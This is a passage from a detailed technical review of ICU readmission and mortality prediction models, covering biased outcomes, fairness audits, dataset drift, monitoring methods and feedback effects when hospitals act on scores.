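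Treatment limits have a similar effect. A patient who has agreed not to return to intensive care can't be readmitted, however ill they become. Staff interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of the discharge process* described patients who went back and forth between the ICU and the ward before anybody settled the goals of care. Two equally ill patients can therefore have different recorded outcomes because one agreed the goals of care a week earlier. Ohbe and colleagues could not explain the twofold differences in readmission rates between Japanese hospitals, and concluded that the rate alone is not enough to judge a unit's quality. The same objection applies to using readmission as a model's only target.

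### How a biased outcome passes the usual tests

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients leave intensive care equally ill, each with 800 stable patients and 200 frail ones. On the ward, 5% of the stable patients and 30% of the frail ones deteriorate enough to need intensive care again. Everyone in group A who needs it is readmitted, but only 60% of those who need it in group B are, perhaps because staff recognize their deterioration later.

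| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate (stable + frail) | 40 + 60 | 40 + 60 |
| Recorded readmissions (stable + frail) | 40 + 60 | 24 + 36 |
| Risk the model learns for stable patients | 5% | 3% |
| Risk the model learns for frail patients | 30% | 18% |
| AUROC against recorded readmissions | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, because 18% of group B's frail patients did return to intensive care. The AUROC is also almost the same, since the model still ranks frail patients above stable ones. But at an alert threshold of 20%, it flags all 200 frail patients in group A and none in group B. Even without being given a patient's group, the model can infer it from the type of insurance or from how often nurses recorded the vital signs.

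If the model can't tell the groups apart, it gives every frail patient a risk of 24% and correctly flags them all. In an audit by group, it would then appear to overestimate risk in group B, where only 18% of frail patients were readmitted. Recalibrating by group would have helped the Dutch cardiac surgery patients, but here it would lower the predicted risk for group B's frail patients to 18% and remove their flags. So before recalibrating for a group with a low readmission rate, a hospital needs to know whether the group is healthier or just gets fewer beds.

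A composite outcome solves part of the problem. If 20 of the 40 group B patients who didn't get a bed die on the ward within the window, their deaths count as events, and the risk for frail patients rises to 24%. The other 20 still count as successful discharges.

### The cost of care as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented case comes from American primary care, not intensive care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care management programme with extra nursing attention and appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The team had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients for 2013 to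 2015.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. To estimate how this affected places in the programme, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

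The score's bias came from its target, the patient's medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The score predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and White patients' $34,059, so a calibration check against costs would have shown little wrong. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients received less care. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

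The team then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. Among the highest-risk 3% of patients, the share who were Black was 14.1% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The last model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

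Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and selecting the sickest patients at each score would have made it 26.9%. This result matters for a hospital that relies on doctors to notice a biased readmission score, though the setting was very different.

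The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The parallel with intensive care is an inference, because none of the studies described here has shown that an ICU readmission score underestimates one group's risk because its members get fewer beds. A hospital could run the same kind of test by taking patients from different groups with equal readmission scores and comparing them on something that depends less on beds, such as early warning scores on the ward or calls to the emergency team.

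### Audits of models that predict death

Most demographic audits of ICU models examine predictions of death, which avoids the problem of beds but doesn't directly test predictions of readmission. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, audited an LSTM that dozens of research teams had used as a benchmark. It predicts death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. They tested it on MIMIC-III (overall AUROC 0.861), then on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford (0.827), and again after retraining it on Stanford's records (0.872).

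The model ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than White patients in all three tests. After retraining, Black patients had the least accurate ranking of any ethnic group but the best average calibration, so an audit that reported only average calibration would have made them appear to be the group the model served best. The size of the ranking gap at Stanford is very uncertain because the records there contain only 354 stays by Black patients, with about 33 deaths, and the last test used only some of those stays. The gap's presence at both hospitals is more convincing evidence than its size.

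How accurate a score is for each insurance group depends on the model. Röösli and colleagues found that in Boston the network ranked risk less accurately among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than among privately insured patients, although the two groups had nearly the same death rate. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, which tested a points score for organ failure on later Boston records, found no such gap, with an AUROC for death in the ICU of 0.82 for Medicaid and 0.81 for private insurance. Both models underestimated the risk for patients on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. A hospital can't assume that one model's weaknesses apply to another, even when the data come from the same place.

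Age probably explains part of the Medicare result. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of death within 30 days, the AUROC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or over. Very old ICU patients may have more similar risks, which would make them harder to rank. The audit found that calibration differed by race. The average predicted and observed risks differed by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and by 3.0 points for patients of other or unknown race.

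An audit should include patients with missing data, because leaving them out can hide serious errors. SOFA-2 ranked patients who did not speak English somewhat less well than English speakers (0.73 against 0.77), with similar calibration. The serious error was in the 347 patients with no recorded language. Of these, 23.1% died in the ICU, and their calibration intercept of 1.14 means that the odds of death were about three times what the score predicted. Perhaps many of them were too ill to answer questions on arrival.

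Small groups can also make a model look fair when it may not be. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's ICU, and reports that it was fair across demographic groups because no difference was statistically significant. The model caught 83% of the events in White patients and 57% of those in Black patients, with a p-value of 0.07. This gap is large but measured imprecisely, so more data are needed to judge whether the model is fair. Splitting patients into smaller groups makes the estimates even less precise. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) studies an LSTM that predicts death in the ICU, and divides patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance together into up to 30 groups. Its test set has 494 deaths, or about 16 per group on average.

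Adding data from other sources does not reliably improve a model's performance for small groups of patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) trained models to predict death in hospital on combinations of data sources and measured how performance changed for patients of each race. The changes were inconsistent, and methods for balancing the data did not explain the gaps between groups.

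### Audits of readmission models

Audits of readmission models are fewer and weaker. Raza (2023), in *Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database*, trained a small neural network to predict return within 30 days, using about 6,500 patients from MIMIC-III, half of whom had returned. According to the audit table, the network missed 12% of the women and 7% of the men who returned, and wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 32% of the men who did not. Raza misreads some of these figures in the text, and states that women were wrongly flagged at a higher rate than men.

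The table is also inconsistent with that sample. In the table, the network catches at least 86% of returning patients in every group. Half of all patients returned, so the network must have flagged at least 43% of the sample, but no group in the table has more than 40% flagged. The audit is useful as a list of things to measure, but not as evidence about who is at a disadvantage.

Two newer audits used MIMIC-IV, but their outcome was return to hospital within 30 days of going home, not return to intensive care. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) used boosted trees and found small gaps between racial groups, 0.011 in AUROC and 3.4 percentage points in the share of readmissions missed. The AUROC gap between types of insurance was larger, at 0.030. The study attributes this gap to patient complexity rather than bias, but the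 cause can't be determined from the size of the gap. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026), the AUROC was about the same across groups, but error rates at a fixed threshold differed, which matters more to a hospital because it acts on which patients are flagged.

These measures all use recorded readmission as the truth, so an audit based on them would have found group B's scores in the made-up example perfectly calibrated.

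### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Error rates will usually differ between groups even when the outcome is recorded perfectly. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 20%, both figures are exactly right, and the hospital flags everyone at 20%. Suppose also that a larger share of older patients than younger ones are at 20%.

| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
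|---|---|---|
| At 20% risk / at 5% risk | 400 / 600 | 100 / 900 |
| Patients who have the outcome | 110 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 20% |
| Share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses | 27% | 69% |
| Share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags | 36% | 9% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet the model misses far more of the younger patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags far more of the older patients who don't. A better choice of threshold can't remove the underlying conflict. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome, a the average predicted risk among patients who have it, and b the average among those who do not. In a calibrated model the average prediction equals p, so

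p = p·a + (1 − p)·b, and therefore p = b / (1 − a + b).

If two groups of patients differ in how often they have the outcome, a calibrated model can't give both groups the same average score among patients who have it and also the same average score among those who don't. The only exception is a model that predicts perfectly, scoring every patient who has the outcome 1 and every other patient 0. Obermeyer and colleagues cite this conflict as the reason to choose a measure that suits how the score is used, and they chose calibration against health.

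When a flag brings a visit from a follow-up nurse, calibration matters most, because patients with the same need should have the same chance of a visit. To catch 73% of the younger patients' events as well, the nurses would have to see about 550 more younger patients with a 5% risk while passing over older patients with the same risk, which is hard to defend. It is still worth knowing that the model misses 69% of younger patients' events, because it may lack a measurement that would identify those in danger.

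False flags deserve more weight when a flag delays discharge. In the example, more than a third of the older patients who would have been fine on the ward would stay longer in intensive care, compared with one in eleven of the younger ones. The hospital could set a higher threshold for holding a patient than for sending a nurse. Calibration still matters, but the damaging error is now overestimating a patient's risk.

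### Five risk groups in Leiden

An average can also hide groups that aren't demographic. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, used an algorithm to find such groups in 12,172 admissions to the ICU of Leiden University Medical Center. The outcome was readmission to the ICU or medium care unit within seven days, and the overall rate was 6.7%. Their model is a set of short rules rather than a neural network, and each rule gives the share of matching patients who were readmitted.

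| Rule | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Peak urea (a waste product that the kidneys remove) at least 12.1, and median breathing rate on the last day at least 23.5 a minute | 494 | 22.3% |
| Slow blood clotting, and average urea above 16.3 | 548 | 19.9% |
| Average white cell count on the last day at least 20.8 | 464 | 16.2% |
| At least six potassium tests on the first day, and no heart or chest surgery | 1,979 | 13.1% |
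| Heart or chest surgery, at least two platelet counts on the first day, and last urea below 9.2 | 3,922 | 1.9% |
| None of these | 3,220 | 5.9% |

News reports by ICT&health and van Elst (2026), in *LUMC ontwikkelt AI-model dat kans op IC-heropnames voorspelt en uitlegt*, both say that patients whose white cell count rises in the last 24 hours are more than three times as likely as average to return. The paper's rule for this group uses a high average count, not a rise, so a patient whose count falls from 30 to 21 as an infection clears would match it, while one whose count doubles from 8 to 16 would not. The group's risk is 2.4 times the average, and only the group with high urea and fast breathing exceeds three times.

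Readmission risk differs about twelvefold across the groups, which the overall rate of 6.7% doesn't show. The groups can also help a doctor decide what to check. A very high white cell count, for example, is a reason to look for infection before the patient leaves, whereas a score of 16% alone doesn't indicate what is wrong. This use is only a suggestion, because the study did not test whether acting on a rule prevents readmissions. Two of the rules also depend on how often staff ordered a test, which can change with laboratory routine.

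A hospital can easily check each rule by counting how many patients match it and how many of those return. However, the model ranked patients less well than boosted trees did on the same test data (AUROC 0.705 against 0.752), though the confidence intervals overlap. If a patient matches two rules, the model uses the readmission rate among everyone who matches either, which can be wrong for patients who match both. Suppose 200 patients matched both of the first two rules and 50 of them (25%) returned. The model would give the next such patient a readmission risk of about 20%.

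Yang and colleagues tested the model only on a random fifth of Leiden's own admissions. The hospital does not yet use the model, and the researchers had not yet studied how clinicians would use it.

Treatment limits also distort the Leiden outcome, because the team had no data on do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate orders. If 50 of the 494 patients in the highest-risk group had such orders and none of them were readmitted, the readmission rate among the others would be about 25% instead of 22.3%. The outcome also leaves out deaths on the ward. Of the patients who were not readmitted, 4.4% (roughly 500 people) died within 30 days, compared with about 850 who were readmitted.

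## Models that degraded after training, and models that changed their own outcomes

A score that is accurate for every group of patients when a hospital adopts it may not stay accurate, because the records, patients or treatment may change. Staff may also change the outcomes by acting on the score, which makes its later performance hard to interpret.

### New record software in Boston

The dates in MIMIC are shifted, so researchers usually have to mix the years when splitting the data, which hides drift. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real year of each stay under a special agreement. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 ICU stays to predict death in the ICU. For each year from 2003 on, they trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year's patients.

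In 2008 the hospital replaced its ICU record software, and the measurements got new identification numbers. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old records relies on item 211, which is now always empty, and was not trained on item 220045, so in effect it treats every patient as if their heart rate had not been measured.

To fix this, the team merged the 181 original items into 68 groups by clinical meaning. The two heart rate items formed one group, and three glucose measurements formed another after conversion to the same unit.

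| Model | Largest fall in AUROC, original items | Largest fall, grouped items | Average AUROC, original items | Average AUROC, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Grouping helped every model, but the LSTM still lost 0.13 at its worst, and both neural networks performed worse than the simpler models. Yearly retraining was a poor substitute for grouping, since most models that used the original items still did not recover quickly. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of records from the new system, perhaps because it accounts for missing values. Two automatic methods, one that compressed the inputs statistically and one that matched item names against a medical dictionary, worked less well than grouping by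 hand.

Mixing the years made the models look better than they were. With the original items, the random forest scored 0.82 when the team ignored dates but averaged 0.76 when it predicted outcomes in later years. With grouped items, the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. These scores are for predicting death, so they don't show how much a readmission model's performance would have dropped, but a readmission model that used the same items would have had the same gaps in its inputs.

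Small changes are easier to miss than a change of software, after which no hospital would knowingly keep using a score without reconnecting its inputs. In 2004, for instance, the Boston records suddenly began to include one blood pressure item much more often.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The clearest case of a change in patients comes from sepsis alerts in early 2020. Epic, which supplies hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in four health systems during the third week before and the third week after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

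Part of this rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of their healthier patients. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, this fall alone would have raised the share to 14%. But alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, so the model also scored more patients as high-risk.

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly identified very sick people. Correct alerts would still not have been useful because, as the team points out, hospitals had built their response to them around bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is a viral disease. Staff can also follow up only so many alerts.

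Other models were more stable. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024), some of them at the software company Dedalus, found that the hospital risk models they followed did not lose performance or produce a surge of alerts during the pandemic.

### Heart surgery across treatment eras

Changes in treatment are harder to isolate. In November 2026, Yesil's *AI Predicts ICU Readmissions After Heart Surgery* described a random forest that predicts return to the ICU after bypass surgery or a catheter procedure to widen the heart's arteries. Its developers trained it on 2,196 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 1,717 from the older MIMIC-III. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.706. Yesil writes that the drop proves that shifting clinical practice degrades a model even within one hospital.

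The fall is large, but it doesn't prove that. The developers trained the model on newer patients and tested it on older ones, which no hospital would do. The 2008 change of record software also separates most of the older patients from the newer ones, and Nestor and colleagues showed that this change could reduce a random forest's performance by more than the fall seen here. The two databases overlap between 2008 and 2012, so unless the developers removed duplicates, some patients may be in both sets, and the real fall would then be larger.

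The starting figure of 0.85 may also have been too high. One of the strongest predictors was the number of invasive procedures, which is another case of leakage if the count covers the whole hospital stay. The readmission rate of 30.7% is also several times the usual rate, which suggests an unusual definition of readmission or selection of patients.

Testing a model on patients from later years gives a better idea of gradual drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on ICU patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019, flagging anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. Of every 100 patients, about 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of them in the later period than in the earlier one, and would wrongly flag seven more of the other 89. That loss over nearly a decade is tolerable for some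 uses, but nobody at the bedside would notice it. The comparison can't separate the effects of changes in treatments, patients and recording habits.

In *Predicting in-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery using machine learning*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) also tested their models on later patients, training on heart surgery patients from 2008 to 2016 and testing on those from 2017 to 2019. Plain logistic regression had the highest AUROC on the later patients, ahead of a random forest and boosted trees. This fits the results from Boston and Korea, where the performance of simpler models fell less when conditions changed.

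### Detecting shifts in Toronto without waiting for outcomes

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of drift in a neural network. It uses records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Its LSTM predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. The monitoring method would also work for a readmission network, although these patients were not leaving intensive care and the LSTM did not predict readmission.

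The method avoids outcomes by watching the network's predictions. The team first took predictions for a reference group of patients, then predictions for a new group, and compared the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a measure of how similar two predictions are, from 0 (far apart) to 1 (identical):

discrepancy² = (average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

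If the sets come from the same kind of patients, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If predictions have an average similarity of 0.8 within each set but only 0.5 between sets, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The usual way to rule out chance is to shuffle the patients between the sets many times and see how often a value that large appears. To find the date of a change, the team repeated the comparison every day on the latest 14 days of patients.

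Two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a much more sensitive one in 2015. This caused no detectable shift, though a hospital might have expected one. At another hospital, doctors ordered fewer of two common blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots), and both changes caused shifts. One happened around 2015 and the other around 2018, though the paper contradicts itself on which came first. The pandemic caused a detectable shift only in the 14-day windows of April 2020, not in a comparison of the whole period.

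The likely explanation is that a model learns partly from doctors' decisions to order a test, as in the lactate example, which *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* also uses.

Some of the shifts worsened performance. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. Some of these groups were small, so the exact sizes of the drops are doubtful. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05 in patients aged 65 or over, while a move in the other direction caused no detectable shift.

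The team then simulated 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020, and updated the network whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used data from the previous 60 days for each update and tested for shifts on 1,000 hospital stays at a time. Longer training made the network worse because it overfitted the recent patients and lost patterns it had learned from earlier ones.

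The size of the gain from updating is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC 0.44 higher than a network left unchanged through the pandemic. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so if 0.44 is a simple difference, the unchanged network scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. But the paper's AUROCs for its main diagnosis groups range from 0.75 to 0.87. The team also appears to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months of data it used to report the gain. An improvement is plausible, but a hospital can't use this figure to decide whether automatic updating is worth the effort.

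The detector's sample size is also a problem, because it tested 1,000 stays at once and an ICU with 1,000 discharges a year would need a year to collect that many.

### How long a hospital waits for a warning

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues that a hospital needs to combine several kinds of monitoring because each has different limits. For example, suppose an ICU has 1,000 discharges a year, about 19 a week, and 7% of patients return or die within seven days, which makes 70 events a year.

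The first checks are on the model's inputs. While the model is performing well, someone records the median, normal range and share of missing values for each input. A program calculates the same figures for recent patients every week and reports any difference too large to be explained by chance. The threshold must be strict because the program tests many inputs. Heo and colleagues' network has 26, and testing each one weekly at the customary 5% level would produce more than one false alarm a week on average. Testing at the 0.1% level would produce about one a year.

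Staff interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* work with models that can fail when a laboratory switches hardware or a new treatment guideline arrives. Somebody in the hospital knows about both changes in advance, so detecting them doesn't require statistics. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, recommend a committee that includes people who understand the system and people who understand its clinical use. Such a committee could require the laboratory to give notice before installing a new machine.

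Distribution tests compare the whole spread of values, usually predicted risks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is simpler than the Toronto method. At each level of risk, it compares the share of old patients below that level with the share of new patients below it, then takes the largest gap. With a large reference group and n new patients, a gap above about 1.36/√n is significant at the 5% level. For a month with 83 discharges, that threshold is 0.15, so the test can miss a change that shifts the share of patients below each level of risk by less than 15 percentage points.

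A change in the link between the inputs and the outcome calls for a method that uses outcomes. The simplest is the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected number of events is the sum of the predicted risks:

ratio = (patients who returned or died) / (sum of predicted risks)

With 70 events expected in a year, chance alone can produce about 53 to 87, or a ratio of observed to expected events from 0.76 to 1.24. After three months, the ratio can range from 0.5 to 1.5.

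A control chart uses the same information but updates after every patient, so it can react sooner to a sudden change. One common type is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a doubling of the odds, it starts at S = 0 and adds, for a patient with predicted risk p,

ln 2 − ln(1 + p) if the patient returned or died, and −ln(1 + p) otherwise,

resetting S to 0 whenever it would become negative. At a predicted risk of 7%, each event adds 0.63 and each patient without an event subtracts 0.07. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds less on returning, 0.51, because the return was less surprising. The chart signals when S passes a limit. With a limit of 4, this takes at least seven events close together, and an accurate model would set off a false alarm about once in three years.

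| Method | Approximate time to detect a change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | One day if an input disappears; two weeks if missing values rise from 5% to 20% | Any change in how the inputs relate to the outcome |
| Distribution test on predictions | One month for a gap of 15 percentage points | The same, and input changes that cancel out in the prediction |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Under two months if events double; six months if they rise by 50%; nearly two years if they rise by 25% | Opposite errors in two groups; worse ranking with a correct average |
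| CUSUM set for doubled odds | Seven weeks if the odds double; about nine months if events rise by 25% | The same; it is also one-sided, so a second chart must watch for overestimated risk |
| AUROC | More than a year for a fall of 0.05 | Wrong percentages with a correct ranking |

These are rough calculations. The times for the ratio give an 80% chance of detection, while those for the chart are averages. The last three methods also must wait another week for each patient's outcome. With 70 events in a year, the 95% margin on the AUROC is about 0.07 either way, so a drop as large as GRU-D++'s in Korea could easily go unnoticed for a year. A single chart for all patients would probably also have missed the Maasstad model's errors in Amsterdam, because they partly cancelled out.

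### A useful flag makes the model look worse

All of the outcome-based methods assume that the score doesn't affect what happens to patients, although hospitals buy it hoping that it will.

In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges, the model flags 175 patients, 35 of whom return or die, as do 35 of the 825 others. The predicted risks are correct, at 20% for flagged patients and 4.2% for the rest. If the hospital now keeps each flagged patient in intensive care for another day, and this prevents 14 of their 35 events, only 21 of the flagged patients (12%) return or die.

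The patients have benefited, but every measure of the model is worse. Its positive predictive value falls from 20% to 12%. It now flags 21 of 56 events instead of 35 of 70, so its sensitivity falls from 50% to 38%. The observed-to-expected ratio is 56/70, or 0.8. The AUROC, which for a two-level score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, drops from 0.67 to 0.61.

Retraining then does harm. The new records contain 175 patients with worrying charts and a 12% event rate, so the retrained model predicts a 12% risk for the next such patient. If the hospital flags patients above 15%, it will no longer flag any of them. They will leave on the usual day, and the 14 events will come back. After the model is retrained on those records, it will predict a 20% risk again, and the hospital will resume flagging these patients.

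Recalibration is no safer, because shifting all the log-odds until the average prediction matches the observed rate would put the predicted risk at about 16% for the flagged patients, whose observed rate is 12%, and at 3.3% for the others, whose real risk is still 4.2%.

### A simulation of repeated retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this problem using records of 130,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They used boosted trees and a form of logistic regression, not neural networks. In the first scenario, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a boosted-tree model on one period to predict death after ICU admission, and simulated its use by doctors in the next. For a set share of correctly flagged patients, they changed the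 recorded outcome from death to survival, as if acting on the flag had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

Even when only 5% of correct flags saved a life, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so 73% of survivors would get a false flag instead of 56%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, ACP Internist's 2023 summary of the published version, reports that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

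The direction of the effect is convincing, but much of its size at the 5% setting may come from a second assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly called safe would die of neglect because staff relied on the missing flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 90 of them. Saving 5% of those 90 changes four or five outcomes. Of the 900 survivors, about 396 have no flag, and letting 1% of them die changes another four. Those four deaths lower the AUROC far more, because the model had ranked these patients among the safest. The specificity results also fit this explanation. Average specificity over all the retrainings fell from 0.60 with no use of the model to 0.48 with 5% of lives saved, and then only to 0.41 with 50% saved. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect. This is surely true when a model is effective,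 but 0.08 is probably too large a loss to expect from a score that rarely changes outcomes.

The second scenario matters for any hospital that runs several alerts. In it, a model for kidney injury prevents some deaths, which changes the records the hospital later uses to train a new model to predict death. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of the kidney model's correct flags worked, and to 0.54 when half of them did. A sepsis or deterioration alert on the wards could affect a readmission score in the same way, even if nobody had ever seen the score.

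In a third scenario, two models run at once, and acting on one model's prediction changes the patient enough to make the other model's prediction out of date. This had little effect when doctors acted on one prediction in ten, but when they acted on three in four, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell by more than a quarter. Recalculating the scores after every change in treatment would avoid much of this, but would require new measurements.

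### An accurate model can do harm

The opposite case is more dangerous, because the model appears to perform better as patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that accurately predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the difference in survival between the groups and raises the AUROC.

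In the ICU, this could happen through treatment limits. If doctors see a high predicted risk and conclude that further intensive care is futile, some patients who would have recovered may die on the ward. With a composite outcome that includes death, each of those deaths counts as a correct prediction. The table compares three possible uses of a score for the same 1,000 discharges.

| Use of the score | Events among 175 flagged patients | Events among 825 others | AUROC | Effect on patients |
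|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 35 | 0.67 | – |
| Flagged patients stay another day | 21 | 35 | 0.61 | 14 fewer events |
| Everyone used to get a follow-up visit; unflagged patients lose theirs | 35 | 50 | 0.63 | 15 more events |
| Doctors limit treatment for flagged patients who could have recovered | 50 | 35 | 0.73 | 15 more events |

The AUROC falls by a similar amount when the score prevents 14 events and when it causes 15, and it is highest when the score leads to deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general version of this pattern for a simple setting, in which patients differ by one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, a change in AUROC shows whether the model helped, but only to someone who also knows the earlier practice and which patients now get the treatment. The model's accuracy before its introduction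 makes no difference. Doctors on real wards have always treated some patients and not others, so a hospital can't apply this result directly to tell whether its model helped.

Their second result is that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it, then either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. For example, if a patient group has a correct predicted risk of 20% and its event rate is still 20% afterwards, any change in its treatment did not affect that rate. A hospital that adopts a useful score should therefore expect the score's calibration to get worse, although monitoring usually aims to keep calibration stable.

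This result is hard to apply in a single ICU, because preventing 14 events would lower the year's total from 70 to 56, and chance alone could cause the same drop. Therefore, after one year, neither a stable ratio of observed to predicted events nor a ratio of 0.8 shows whether the score works. More events than predicted is still a reason to investigate. Fewer events than predicted could mean that the score helped prevent them, that patients were healthier, or that the ICU lacked beds to readmit patients.

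Giovanni Cinà, one of the paper's two lead contributors, worked at both Pacmed and Amsterdam UMC, so at least one person connected with the Dutch discharge tool knew this problem well.

### Records, hidden scores and randomized display

The easiest remedy is for the hospital to record each patient's score, whether and when a doctor saw it, and whether the discharge, follow-up or treatment limits changed as a result. Vaid and colleagues consider this urgent, because without such a log nobody can later tell which outcomes the score influenced.

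A log alone does not repair the training data. The team tried adding a marker for patients whose care had changed, but the models relied too heavily on it and did worse on later patients. They also tried leaving those patients out. Neither method fully restored the specificity in their main scenario. If staff act on every readmission flag, leaving those patients out removes everyone at high risk, and the model cannot learn what high risk looks like. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as discharge today or discharge tomorrow. These models need data on why doctors chose each option, and the causal forest from Boston showed that it is hard to be sure the records contain all the reasons.

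A hospital could instead calculate a score for every patient but hide it for a random tenth, who get ordinary care. Those patients' outcomes show whether the predictions are still right, and are safe to use for retraining. A single hospital would again have too few events, though. With 1,000 discharges a year, it would see seven among the patients whose scores were hidden, and couldn't tell correct odds from odds that were wrong by a factor of two. Hiding scores makes sense for a group of ten or twenty hospitals that share a model, but hardly for one.

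Showing the score for only a random selection of patients addresses both problems, because the patients whose scores are hidden provide data the score hasn't influenced, and comparing the two groups shows whether the score helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best design, in which only some randomly chosen caregivers receive the model. They warn against comparing the years before and after the model's introduction, since other policies change too. The unexplained rise in early readmission in Japan was about as large as the 20% reduction in the example.

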